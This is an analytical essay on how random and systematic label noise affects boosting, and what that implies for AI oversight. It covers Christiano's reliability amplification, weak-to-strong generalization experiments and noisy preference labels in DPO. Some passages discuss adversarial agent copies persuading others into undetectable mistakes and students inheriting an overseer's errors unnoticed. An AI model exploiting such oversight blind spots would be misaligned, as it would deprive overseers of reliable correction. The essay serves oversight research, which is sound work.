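| Training examples in the leaf | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
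|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 32% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.2% | 25% |

A vote over two base classifiers estimates two numbers from the whole data set, while a tree must estimate one for every leaf. This difference is large on the 21-feature benchmark. A tree can find a penalizer's label by checking the last ten features one at a time until five have the same value, which is the label. This takes 252 leaves. Long and Servedio's data sets have 2,000 penalizers each, or about eight per leaf, and Freund's smaller ones have fewer than two per leaf.

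Freund measured the effect of richer base classifiers on Mease and Wyner's problem, where the label depends on the sum of five features. He tried decision stumps and two-level trees built from the same tests. The table gives the average error on 2,000 test examples.

| Booster | Stumps, 10% flipped | Two-level trees, 10% flipped | Stumps, 20% flipped | Two-level trees, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
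| AdaBoost | 19.3% | 21.4% | 29.4% | 32.3% |
| LogitBoost | 15.9% | 18.7% | 26.7% | 29.3% |
| RobustBoost | 13.5% | 14.8% | 23.8% | 25.3% |

Trees did worse than stumps in every case. These errors are measured against the noisy labels. Switching from stumps to trees raised AdaBoost's clean error by about 2.6 percentage points at 10% noise and 4.8 at 20%. The gap also grew with noise for the other two boosters. Freund gives no results for clean labels, so the trees might have been somewhat worse anyway, but the growing gap suggests that they were fitting the flipped labels.

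### Underfitting and overfitting

A model underfits if it does poorly even on its training data, and overfits if it does well there by learning accidental details that don't carry over to new examples. With random flips the two are easy to tell apart, because a perfect classifier disagrees with about a fraction η of the training labels. A booster that disagrees with many more has missed the best available rule, and one that disagrees with fewer must have fitted some of the wrong labels.

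On the 21-feature benchmark with 10% noise, AdaBoost disagreed with 28% of its training labels. Freund points out that this is underfitting. XGBoost instead overfitted in the experiment by Eisenbürger and colleagues, where it gradually learned to predict the wrong labels in its training data.

Both failures arise because mislabelled examples with large negative margins strongly influence the vote. If the base classifiers are too simple to isolate those examples, the booster can reduce their penalties only by changing its predictions on other examples, such as the penalizers. If the base classifiers are flexible, the booster can fit the wrong labels directly.

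Overfitting and underfitting have different remedies, however. More data helps against overfitting, but the theorem already assumes unlimited data. Richer base classifiers can fix the underfitting in the four-example construction, but they also make it easier to fit flipped labels, so they would make a booster that already overfits worse.

### Why the theorem doesn't explain the early experiments

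Long and Servedio began by observing that AdaBoost does badly on noisy data, citing Dietterich's experiments among others. They asked whether its exponential weights were the only cause, or whether minimising any convex potential would cause the same problem. Their theorem may not explain Dietterich's results, although it seems to.

But Dietterich boosted full decision trees, which can isolate small groups of examples. Unless identical examples have opposite labels, a weighted vote over flexible enough trees can fit every training label, right or wrong. Scaling up the weights in that vote then pushes the total potential towards zero. The potential therefore has no bad minimum like the one in the theorem, where the flipped copies stop the booster from fitting the data better.

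The theorem therefore concerns a different failure from the one Dietterich most likely observed. It shows that capping the weights or collecting more data can't always prevent a booster from failing, but it gives no estimate of how much accuracy boosted trees will lose on natural data. It may be more relevant to boosted stumps, such as those in the comparison by McDonald and colleagues, where both kinds of failure are possible. Comparing the training error with the noise rate would help to distinguish them.

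### How can AdaBoost be consistent?

Proofs that AdaBoost is consistent (that its error approaches the lowest possible with enough data), such as Bartlett and Traskin's from 2007, allow for noisy labels. If the true labels follow a fixed rule, the classifier with the lowest possible error on the noisy labels makes no errors on the true labels. Under the right conditions, AdaBoost therefore overcomes random label noise completely, given enough data.

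Votes over the two coordinates fail one of these conditions because they can't bring the potential as low as the ideal scores do. Adding the sign of the first coordinate as a base classifier lets the votes reach the same potential as the ideal scores.

A rich set of base classifiers isn't enough on its own, because it lets the booster fit the flipped labels in a finite training set. The booster also has to limit how closely it fits the data, and relax that limit slowly enough as the data set grows. In Zhang and Yu's 2005 analysis, early stopping does this. Early stopping fails on the rotated four-example data because no weighted vote over those two base classifiers can get close to the ideal scores, however many rounds the booster runs.

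Consistency describes the limit of infinite training data, so it doesn't determine how many examples a booster needs. On Mease and Wyner's problem, the ideal score jumps from −1.10 to 1.10 as the sum of five features passes 2.5. No vote over two-level trees can reproduce this jump exactly, because each path through such a tree tests only two features. Freund's two-level trees were therefore still too simple for the consistency proofs to apply, yet with 2,000 training examples they already did worse than stumps.

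## Which part of boosting does an error-prone overseer play?

Training labels often come from an overseer, a person or model whose judgements another model (the student) learns from. Boosting turns inaccurate classifiers into an accurate one. Whether it can also compensate for an overseer's mistakes depends on where they enter the procedure, because boosting uses the labels to correct the base classifiers and has no way to correct the labels.

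### Mistakes in the votes and mistakes in the labels

Suppose a reviewer judges whether computer programs work by reading them. If someone can also run every program through a complete set of tests, the test results can serve as labels and the reviewer can act as the weak learner. She looks at the programs that earlier rules got wrong and suggests a new rule that does somewhat better than chance on them. Her rule can still make errors, which boosting is designed to remove.

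A reviewer in this role must do more than be right most of the time. If her verdicts never change, they amount to a single base classifier, even if they are right on 90% of the programs. Once AdaBoost has added that classifier to the vote, the same verdicts are of no further use. A weak learner has to find something new about the programs it previously misjudged.

Without the tests, her verdicts become the labels. The booster measures every error against them, so nothing in the procedure can reveal a wrong verdict. Suppose her only mistake is to reject every working program written in a style she doesn't know, and such programs make up 10% of the total. A student that copies her perfectly then has a measured error of zero, while one that is always right has a measured error of 10%. The copy would also score better on held-out data, because she would label those programs in the same way.

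Random mistakes are less harmful because they leave the ranking of classifiers unchanged. But the 1 − η limit that Kalai and Servedio proved still applies. Since 1 − η is the overseer's own accuracy, a booster that treats its weak learner as a black box can't guarantee a student more accurate than the overseer who labelled the data.

The boosting papers don't discuss overseers of AI systems, so this division into two roles is an inference from how the algorithms work.

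### Christiano's reliability amplification

In October 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to deal with unreliable agents. He called the problem reliability amplification. The aim is to use copies of an AI agent that usually behaves well to build one that behaves well much more reliably.

The problem arose from another of Christiano's ideas. His *Capability amplification* (2016) describes how a person could get better answers out of a weak agent by splitting a hard question into easier ones. Suppose the agent can't say whether table salt or sugar is more soluble in water. The person asks how much of each dissolves in a litre, gets the answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms, and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. But if the agent had answered 3.6 kilograms for salt, the person would have wrongly concluded that salt is more soluble.

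Errors accumulate quickly this way. If an answer depends on ten subanswers, each wrong 1% of the time, at least one is wrong 9.6% of the time. If each subanswer depends on ten others, the figure is 63%.

Christiano's remedy for a single decision has three steps:

1. Take three independent copies of the agent.
2. Let them talk for a while, then have each one propose an action.
3. Have each copy vote for every proposal it approves of, and choose at random among the proposals with the most votes.

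Christiano assumes that each copy is well-behaved with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε. At ε = 1%, two or more of the three copies are adversarial only 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is adversarial 2.9% of the time, so the scheme's value depends on how well it handles this case. Choosing a proposal at random would pick the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be about 1%. If the two good copies can recognise a good proposal well enough to halve that risk, the failure rate falls to about 0.5%. Christiano argues that any non-negligible advantage over chance would help, since repeating the procedure could greatly reduce the failure rate.

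If the good copies always recognise each other's proposals, the error falls from ε to about 3ε². In the example with ten subanswers, voting on each one would reduce the error from 1% to 0.3% at the next level and 0.03% at the level after that. Without voting, it would grow to 9.6% and then 63%. Voting makes the error shrink from level to level only if the initial error is below about 3.5%, because above that, splitting the question adds errors faster than voting removes them.

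Christiano also names conditions under which the scheme fails. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agent picks among them at random. If copies with different good answers can't agree on one of them, they may be unable to single out the bad answer, in which case the error stays at 1%. The copies also need roughly equal abilities, because a much more capable adversary could talk the other two into a mistake they can't detect.

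### What takes the place of the correct label?

Nothing outside the group tells Christiano's agents which proposal is right. Their approval of each other's proposals takes the place of the correct label.

The unreliable agents are most like base classifiers, because the scheme combines their votes. But the scheme does no reweighting, and no agent specialises in the cases that the others got wrong. In this respect it is closer to bagging, which also relies on voters that don't share mistakes. Christiano doesn't make either comparison. Both are inferences from his description, as is the resemblance between his "advantage over chance" and a weak learner's.

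The overseer's role changes once another model learns from the combined answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes one such training method, iterated amplification. A person and several copies of the student model work out an answer together, and the student learns to predict such answers. As the student improves, the joint answers should improve too. The method does not assume an outside source of correct labels, and only the person's way of combining subanswers defines a good answer. The joint answers are therefore the labels, and any mistakes in them are label noise.

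Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The student learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. But a hand-coded algorithm took the person's place, and it could look up basic facts, such as whether two points are connected, without error. The experiments show that a student can learn from labels built from small steps, but not how a person's mistakes would affect it.

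Two details of the set-up suggest how those mistakes could go unnoticed, although the paper doesn't discuss them in these terms. First, the tasks became harder whenever the student could predict at least 85% of the generated answers, and a student could also reach that threshold by learning to predict wrong answers. Second, the algorithm in the person's role handled only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task. A second model learned from these to imitate the algorithm, and then generated the training data. If a person made a habitual mistake in those queries, the imitator could repeat it throughout the data.

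Christiano acknowledges a risk of this sort in *Prize for probable problems*, which lists obstacles that might defeat his whole approach. One is that amplification may amplify some kinds of error that nobody can easily control.

He expects rare failures to matter less in reinforcement learning, where the overseer gives rewards and the student tries to maximise them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the overseer fails 1% of the time, the average reward for an action changes by at most 0.01, so the student should still avoid very bad actions. This only works if the failures are spread evenly across actions. If the overseer nearly always fails on one action, that action's average reward could be completely wrong.

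### What disagreements between student and overseer reveal

Boosting treats every disagreement between the vote and a label as an error in the vote, which is a good assumption early in training but a bad one later.

Take a task with two classes in which 10% of the overseer's labels are wrong. Suppose that the student is right 95% of the time and that its mistakes are independent of the overseer's. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

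- The label is wrong and the student is right on 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% of examples.
- The label is right and the student is wrong on 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of examples.

The disagreements therefore cover 14% of the examples, and 68% of them (9.5/14) are label errors. If the student is right 99% of the time, that share rises to 92%.

The last column of the table shows what happens if a training rule gives the disagreements half the total weight, as AdaBoost does with the latest base classifier's mistakes.

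| Student's accuracy | Examples on which they disagree | Disagreements that are label errors | Training weight on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 31% | 17% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% | 26% |
| 95% | 14% | 68% | 34% |
| 99% | 10.8% | 92% | 46% |

Once the student is more accurate than the overseer, most disagreements are the overseer's mistakes. As the student improves, a rule that concentrates on disagreements trains it on more of these mistakes. Giving up on persistent disagreements, as BrownBoost does, would avoid this, but it would also stop the student from learning from cases where the overseer is right.

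The same disagreements are useful for finding wrong labels. With 1,000 examples and a student that is right 95% of the time, the 140 disagreements include 95 of the 100 label errors. A perfect check of those 140 would leave only five wrong labels. If the same overseer instead answers those 140 questions again, making mistakes independent of the first round, about 14 of the new labels will be wrong. Adding the five errors that the student and overseer share gives about 19 wrong labels, down from 100, after 140 extra answers.

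This calculation depends heavily on independence, which is hard to justify for a student that learned from the overseer's labels. Suppose 50 of the 100 label errors are systematic, and the student has learned to repeat those 50 but is right on everything else. The student is still right 95% of the time, but it now disagrees with the overseer on only 50 examples, all of them label errors. Checking every disagreement perfectly would still leave the 50 systematic errors in place.

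### Asking the overseer again

Another way to reduce label noise is to ask the overseer each question several times and take the majority answer. If each answer is wrong with probability 10%, independently of the others, the majority of three is wrong when two or three answers are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

The majority of five is wrong 0.86% of the time. Taking a majority doesn't reduce systematic errors. In the middle column below, the overseer gets the same 5% of the questions wrong every time, and independent errors on the rest bring the total to 10%.

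| Answers per question | All errors independent | Half of the errors systematic | All errors systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% | 10% |

Agreement between the answers can also mislead. The overseer in the middle column gives five identical answers to about 78% of the questions, and about 6% of those answers are wrong, whereas almost none would be if all the errors were independent.

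Voting increases the error rate on questions that the overseer usually gets wrong. If the overseer has a 60% chance of answering a question wrongly, the majority of three answers is wrong 65% of the time and the majority of five 68%. Christiano treats such failures as a separate problem, security amplification, where the goal is to make the inputs that cause bad behaviour harder to find. He first hoped to solve it by splitting inputs into pieces so small that no single agent sees the whole, but later concluded that this can't work on its own.

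*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It asked the models for each move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead. If there are only two possible answers and errors are independent, this rule reduces an error rate of 0.1% per vote to about one in a billion per move. An error rate of 10% per vote would still leave about 1,400 wrong moves over the whole puzzle, so this kind of voting needs voters that are already accurate.

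The puzzle also has one correct move at each step, which avoids Christiano's problem of choosing among many good answers. A few moves needed far more votes than the rest, so errors were more common at some steps than at others, but the paper reports that the errors were independent enough for the voting to work.

Christiano's agents talk before they vote, which could weaken this independence. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes MAKER's voting as redundancy but leaves debate between language models out of its mathematical model, because debate messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. One mistaken agent could persuade the others to accept its answer. Discussion may still be necessary when good answers differ, so there is a trade-off between reaching agreement and keeping errors independent.

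### Why less noise doesn't restore the guarantee

If asking five times reduces the noise rate from 10% to 0.86%, a convex potential booster will usually do better. But it has no guarantee that covers every data set, because Long and Servedio's theorem also holds at the lower rate.

What changes is how hard a data set has to be to defeat the booster. For the four-example construction, the slope equations give these thresholds for γ, below which the booster fails:

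| Answers per question | Noise rate | Threshold, AdaBoost's potential | Threshold, LogitBoost's potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.074 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.061 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 0.049 | 0.007 |

When γ = 0.055, the classifier that minimises AdaBoost's potential still fails with three answers per question but succeeds with five. At γ = 0.04, even five are too few. LogitBoost, with its capped weights, benefits much more from extra answers. More answers always lower the value of γ below which a classifier fails, but that value stays above zero as long as any noise remains.

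In practice, someone with a finite data set could remove every error by asking each question enough times. With 15 independent answers per question, the majority is wrong about 0.003% of the time, so 1,000 majority labels have a 97% chance of containing no mistakes, in which case the booster would be working with clean data. This is an inference from the independence assumption, and it doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that a fixed and exact proportion of labels is flipped. The method takes 15,000 answers and doesn't correct systematic errors.

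### What doesn't carry over from the theorem

The theorem applies to weighted votes over a fixed set of base classifiers, with labels flipped at random and data that Long and Servedio chose to make the booster fail. It does not show that every AI system with a fallible overseer will fail.

One of the broader readings that Mansour and colleagues collected is that any method based on a convex surrogate loss is "inherently ill-suited to random label noise". Taken literally, this would include most neural network classifiers, which usually train on the logistic loss or its multiclass version.

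But a neural network learns its own features. Its loss is generally not a convex function of its weights, even if it is convex in the score, so a point of zero slope need not be a global minimum, and the proof's last step no longer applies. The network may also be able to give every example its ideal score, which the two coordinates in the construction couldn't do. Networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits when wrong labels heavily outnumber correct ones, as long as the correct label is the most common one for each kind of digit.

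The closest case in modern practice is probably a network whose features stay frozen while someone trains a final linear layer on them with the logistic loss. This is logistic regression over a fixed set of features, which the theorem does cover. Even there, it implies only that failure is possible for some features and some data. (Neither this comparison nor the argument about learned features comes from Long and Servedio.)

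The theorem assumes random flips, which also limits how well it applies to overseers. People and models tend to make mistakes for reasons, such as fatigue, a confusing question or a persuasive wrong answer, and some of those reasons recur. A flexible student that learns such a mistake is fitting its labels well, whereas the booster in the theorem fits them badly. Finding out how often strong students copy their overseers' mistakes takes experiments with weak supervisors, such as those in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues.

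## What happens when strong models learn from error-prone supervisors?

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know what will happen when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They studied an analogy in which a small language model supervised a much larger student. Most later work on the question starts from their December 2023 results.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

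They trained a small model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and then trained the large model on the small model's labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on true labels to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − supervisor's accuracy).

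If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student trained on its labels 70%, and the same student trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered 50% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy it reaches with true labels. A student that copies all of the supervisor's mistakes recovers none of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. On 22 yes/no language tasks, the students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when they were close in size to their supervisors, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. When predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the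 gap, and almost never more than 20%.

Some of this success may come from pretraining, since the students' pretraining data probably included human answers to similar questions. A smaller experiment with images avoids this problem. Burns and colleagues labelled photographs with AlexNet, an old image classifier that was 56.6% accurate. They used these labels to train a linear layer on top of a stronger vision model that had been pretrained without labels. The resulting classifier was 64.2% accurate, compared with 74.9% for one trained on true labels. It therefore closed about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the classifier trained on true labels.

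### Letting the student disagree

Training on the supervisor's labels also rewards the student for copying mistakes. To counter this, Burns and colleagues changed the label that the student learns from to a mixture:

(1 − α) × the supervisor's label + α × the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no.

The value of α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this "confidence loss" raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

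To compare this with how BrownBoost gives up on examples, we can calculate how strongly one label pulls on the student, measured as the slope of the loss with respect to the student's score. The table shows the pull towards "no" when the supervisor's label is "no", the student leans towards "yes", and α is 0.75.

| Student's probability of "yes" | Ordinary loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.15 |
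| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Under the ordinary loss, as in LogitBoost, a label pulls harder on the student the more confidently the student disagrees with it. The confidence loss greatly reduces this pull. Like BrownBoost's potential, the confidence loss isn't convex in the margin, so Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't cover it. Both methods also rely on the labels more early in training than later.

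But BrownBoost only ignores a suspect label, while the confidence loss partly replaces it with the student's answer. The negative value in the first row means the example pushes the student further towards "yes". At the other extreme, a very confident student is still subject to a quarter of the ordinary pull, whereas BrownBoost's weights fall almost to zero. The confidence loss also has no equivalent of BrownBoost's target error.

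A pretrained student has knowledge about the task that doesn't come from the noisy labels, so its disagreement with a label is better evidence that the label is wrong than BrownBoost's disagreement is.

### Random and systematic errors at the same rate

Burns and colleagues found that students trained in the ordinary way agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, which is surprising because a larger model should be better able to imitate.

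Copying increased during training when the student was much stronger than its supervisor. Accuracy often rose and then fell, even before the student had seen all the examples once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But finding that moment requires true labels, and stopping according to the supervisor's labels gained only about five points.

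To find out whether the kind of error matters, Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisor's mistakes with artificial ones at the same rate. They flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the questions a well-trained large model was most or least confident about. The results varied widely. The student often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random, but it quickly learned the mistakes when they were on the longest questions.

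Another experiment separates the two kinds of error more cleanly. Burns and colleagues trained logistic regressions on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The supervisors could use only the first few features, while the student could use all of them and so reproduce any supervisor exactly.

- When the supervisor supplied the labels, the student did little better than the supervisor.
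- When Burns and colleagues instead flipped true labels at random, at the supervisor's error rate, the student was much more accurate than its labels.
- When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features, the student got back to about that supervisor's accuracy. It removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

This is also the closest any of these studies comes to the setting of Long and Servedio's theorem, although Burns and colleagues weren't testing the theorem. Randomly flipping labels did not make logistic regression fail here, which suggests that features from a language model need not resemble the four-example construction.

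Burns and colleagues also made imitation as easy as possible by adding a sentence to each question that gave away the supervisor's answer. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. This is worrying if future models can predict human judgements very well. They warn that their main experiments may be too optimistic because their students were not especially good at imitating small models.

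### Which errors does a student inherit?

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact answer for a simple kind of student. The student fits a linear model to the supervisor's labels, and they measure errors by their average square. The supervisor's error then splits into two parts:

- an inherited part, which the student's features can represent;
- a filtered part, which they can't.

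The student's error is the error it inherits from the supervisor plus a floor, the error it would have even with true labels. It therefore beats the supervisor only if the part of the supervisor's error that it filters out is larger than the floor.

In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations. The student's error is 3 when most of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 when most of it lies within. Choosing the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a mistake.

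Li and Cai also prove that one can't tell from unlabelled data alone whether training will help. They describe two situations in which the supervisor's answers are the same, and so are the student's, but the true answers differ. The student's squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other, so some true labels are needed to tell which situation one is in. The number needed depends partly on how many supervisors there are to choose from, and a more complex student doesn't by itself require more. The theory doesn't cover training a whole neural network, where the student's features change as it learns.

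*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tests experimentally whether the similarity between supervisor and student predicts how much the student gains. It pairs four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the language tasks from 2023. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that gains depend on how well the two models' knowledge complements each other, not only on accuracy.

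Two other theoretical papers consider how long to train the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends against training for too long, because the student may overfit to its supervisor. Stopping early can reduce this copying, but it doesn't remove the bias from the labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its model of the problem, a student trained briefly on biased labels doesn't reach the right answer even with unlimited data.

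### Dropping the labels that look wrong

Another option is to remove suspect labels before training. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Generalised cross-entropy, a loss designed for noisy labels, brought no improvement.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, had much more success by using the supervisor's internal activations. They trained a small network on questions with known answers to predict from these activations whether the supervisor's answer was correct. They then applied the network to other sets of questions and trained the student on only the highest-scoring labels.

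The table shows average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The supervisors were OLMo2-1B, which was right 43.1% of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B, which was right 52.6% of the time.

| What the student trained on | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Supervisor's labels, chosen at random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Labels about which the supervisor was confident | 75.1% | 85.7% |
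| Labels on which two weak models agreed | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Filtering by trust score worked about as well as true labels for both students. The supervisor's confidence was much less useful, as Burns and colleagues had found. Agreement between two weak models didn't reliably help either, perhaps because they made some of the same mistakes.

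The gains were smaller in mathematics. With Qwen3-1.7B as the supervisor, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 18.9% to 26.0% without filtering and to 26.6% with filtering. Training on true labels raised it to 27.4%.

This method still needs correct labels, because someone must first supply the questions with known answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that the trust scores became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. So the method is most promising where people can check some answers of the same type as those they can't.

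### Boosting the supervisors

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, use boosting itself to build a better supervisor. They adapt AdaBoost to language models, which produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The weights belong to the tokens of the correct answers instead of to whole examples. In each round, a new copy of the weak model trains on a sample of tokens drawn according to their weights, and gets the vote

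α = ln((1 − ε)/ε) + ln(ε₀/(1 − ε₀)),

where ε is the copy's weighted error and ε₀ is the error of the model before any training. The tokens that the copy got wrong then gain weight, as in AdaBoost. Boosting stops if ε isn't below ε₀.

AdaBoost usually requires an error below 50%, which is hard to meet when there are thousands of possible tokens. The second term relaxes this requirement. If training reduces the model's error from 70% to 60%, the first term is −0.41 and the second is 0.85, so the copy still gets a positive vote of 0.44.

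After at most five rounds, the copies vote on the answers to new questions, and the student trains on those answers. In the experiments below, the weak models were copies of Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B. In the rows marked "hard", the weak models trained on easy questions and labelled harder ones.

| Questions | One weak model | Boosted weak models | Student of one | Student of boosted models | Student with true labels |
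|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 54.0% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| Quartz (reasoning) | 81.3% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| Math-mc | 61.7% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% |
| ARC, hard | 43.0% | 45.8% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
| Quartz, hard | 81.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Math-mc, hard | 33.0% | 37.0% | 55.9% | 59.7% | 60.9% |

Boosting the supervisors improved the student by 1.3 to 3.9 percentage points. The paper's text gives 1.17 points for the last row, but that is the gap between the student's result and the result with true labels. The gains are consistent, but the table has no error bars, so the smallest gains may not be meaningful.

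The reweighting relies on correct answers to the labelled questions. An overseer can supply votes or labels, and here the weak models supply votes, whose mistakes boosting can correct. The ensemble's remaining mistakes then become labels for the student, without any further reweighting. The main experiments don't add errors to the labels that guide the boosting, so they don't test whether label noise would make it fail. I expect such noise would cause trouble similar to what Dietterich saw with decision trees.

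An earlier paper, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), tried both AdaBoost and gradient boosting on weak supervisors. Agrawal and colleagues describe the gains as limited.

### Are errors in human preference labels random?

Companies train chatbots partly on preference labels, which people make by comparing two answers and picking the better one. They often train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

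Estimates of how many of these labels are wrong vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives 3.6% for the HelpSteer data set, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. It is hard to believe that 48% of SHP's labels were flipped at random, because that would shrink every difference in error to about 4% of its true size, and learning would take roughly 500 times as many examples as with clean labels. Some of the flagged labels probably come from comparisons on which people reasonably disagree.

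*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes annotator disagreement caused by lost concentration or misread instructions, which is noise, from disagreement caused by different values. The second kind is information about the task, and treating one side as mistaken would discard it.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that noise in preference data isn't uniform, because complex or ambiguous questions produce more disagreement. Such noise would be closer to Massart noise than to uniform random flips, as long as the majority is still right on each question.

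Annotators' errors are more serious if they tend in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators' state while they work can shift their judgements in a consistent direction on certain questions, and that annotators working under the same conditions can share the shift. Suppose two answers are equally good, but annotators pick the more cautious one 53% of the time. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, so the reward model learns to overvalue the cautious answer by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. The paper supports its claim with an argument and an illustration, so it doesn't establish how large such shifts are in practice.

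Papers in this literature don't all use "systematic" in the same sense. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), annotators rate how strongly they prefer an answer, and "systematic shift noise" moves each rating one step up or down with equal probability. Unlike the systematic errors discussed here, those errors have no consistent direction and would largely average out.

The evidence therefore suggests that errors in preference labels aren't spread evenly, but it doesn't show what share of them would recur if the same people answered again. That share can't be worked out from an overall noise rate. Estimating it would require the same people to judge the same comparisons repeatedly, and answers that there is good reason to trust to check their judgements against.

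### Correcting a loss for flipped preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. The margin z of a comparison measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. DPO's penalty is ln(1 + e^(−z)), the same function as LogitBoost's potential.

If random flips have a known rate ε, we can correct for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO:

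[(1 − ε) × penalty for the label as given − ε × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random flips, this equals the ordinary penalty with the true label. We can see how it works by writing φ(z) for DPO's penalty. Since φ(−z) = φ(z) + z, the formula simplifies to

φ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

At a noise rate of 10%, the corrected loss is φ(z) − z/8, so the correction adds ⅛ to the weight of every comparison. When the model is very confident and right, a correctly labelled comparison has a weight of about ⅛ and a flipped one about 9/8. Nine correct labels therefore balance one flipped label, as they do with the Perspectron.

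The corrected penalty is convex, but it falls below zero as the margin grows, so Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to it, just as it does not apply to the unhinged loss. With a known noise rate and unlimited data, a classifier that minimised the penalty would label their four examples correctly. On a finite data set, a flexible model can keep lowering the penalty by fitting every label, including the wrong ones.

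This may explain why the correction helps only partly in practice. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports a test in which up to 30% of the labels in a safety data set were flipped at random. Performance fell more slowly with Robust DPO and a simpler variant, cDPO, than with plain DPO, but still fell noticeably at the higher noise rates.

Newer methods try to identify which labels are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one that gives less weight to suspect comparisons, and tests it against chatbots trained by plain DPO on the original labels. Plain DPO won 45.9% of contests against these chatbots when 10% of its training labels were flipped, and 34.5% when 30% were flipped. The reweighted method won more than half at every noise rate, averaging 54.1%. It also won 52.8% without any added flips, so some of its advantage doesn't come from handling the flips.

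*PLC-DPO* (2026) instead partly reverses suspect labels, much as the confidence loss does, and reached almost the same mean in that test, 54.0%. With 20% of the labels flipped, it gave the flipped comparisons an average probability of 47% of being wrong and the untouched ones 20%. Because there are four times as many untouched comparisons, they account for about 62% of the total probability of error. Some of them may really be wrong, but this shows how hard it is to find even random errors. In the reweighted method, the researchers had flipped at most half of the flagged comparisons, which is a reason to reduce a suspect label's weight instead of reversing it.

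These tests used random flips, which are easier to handle than mistakes that follow a pattern. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) derives a loss that allows a different flip probability for each comparison, but estimating those probabilities from the same labels is hard, especially when annotators consistently make the same mistake.
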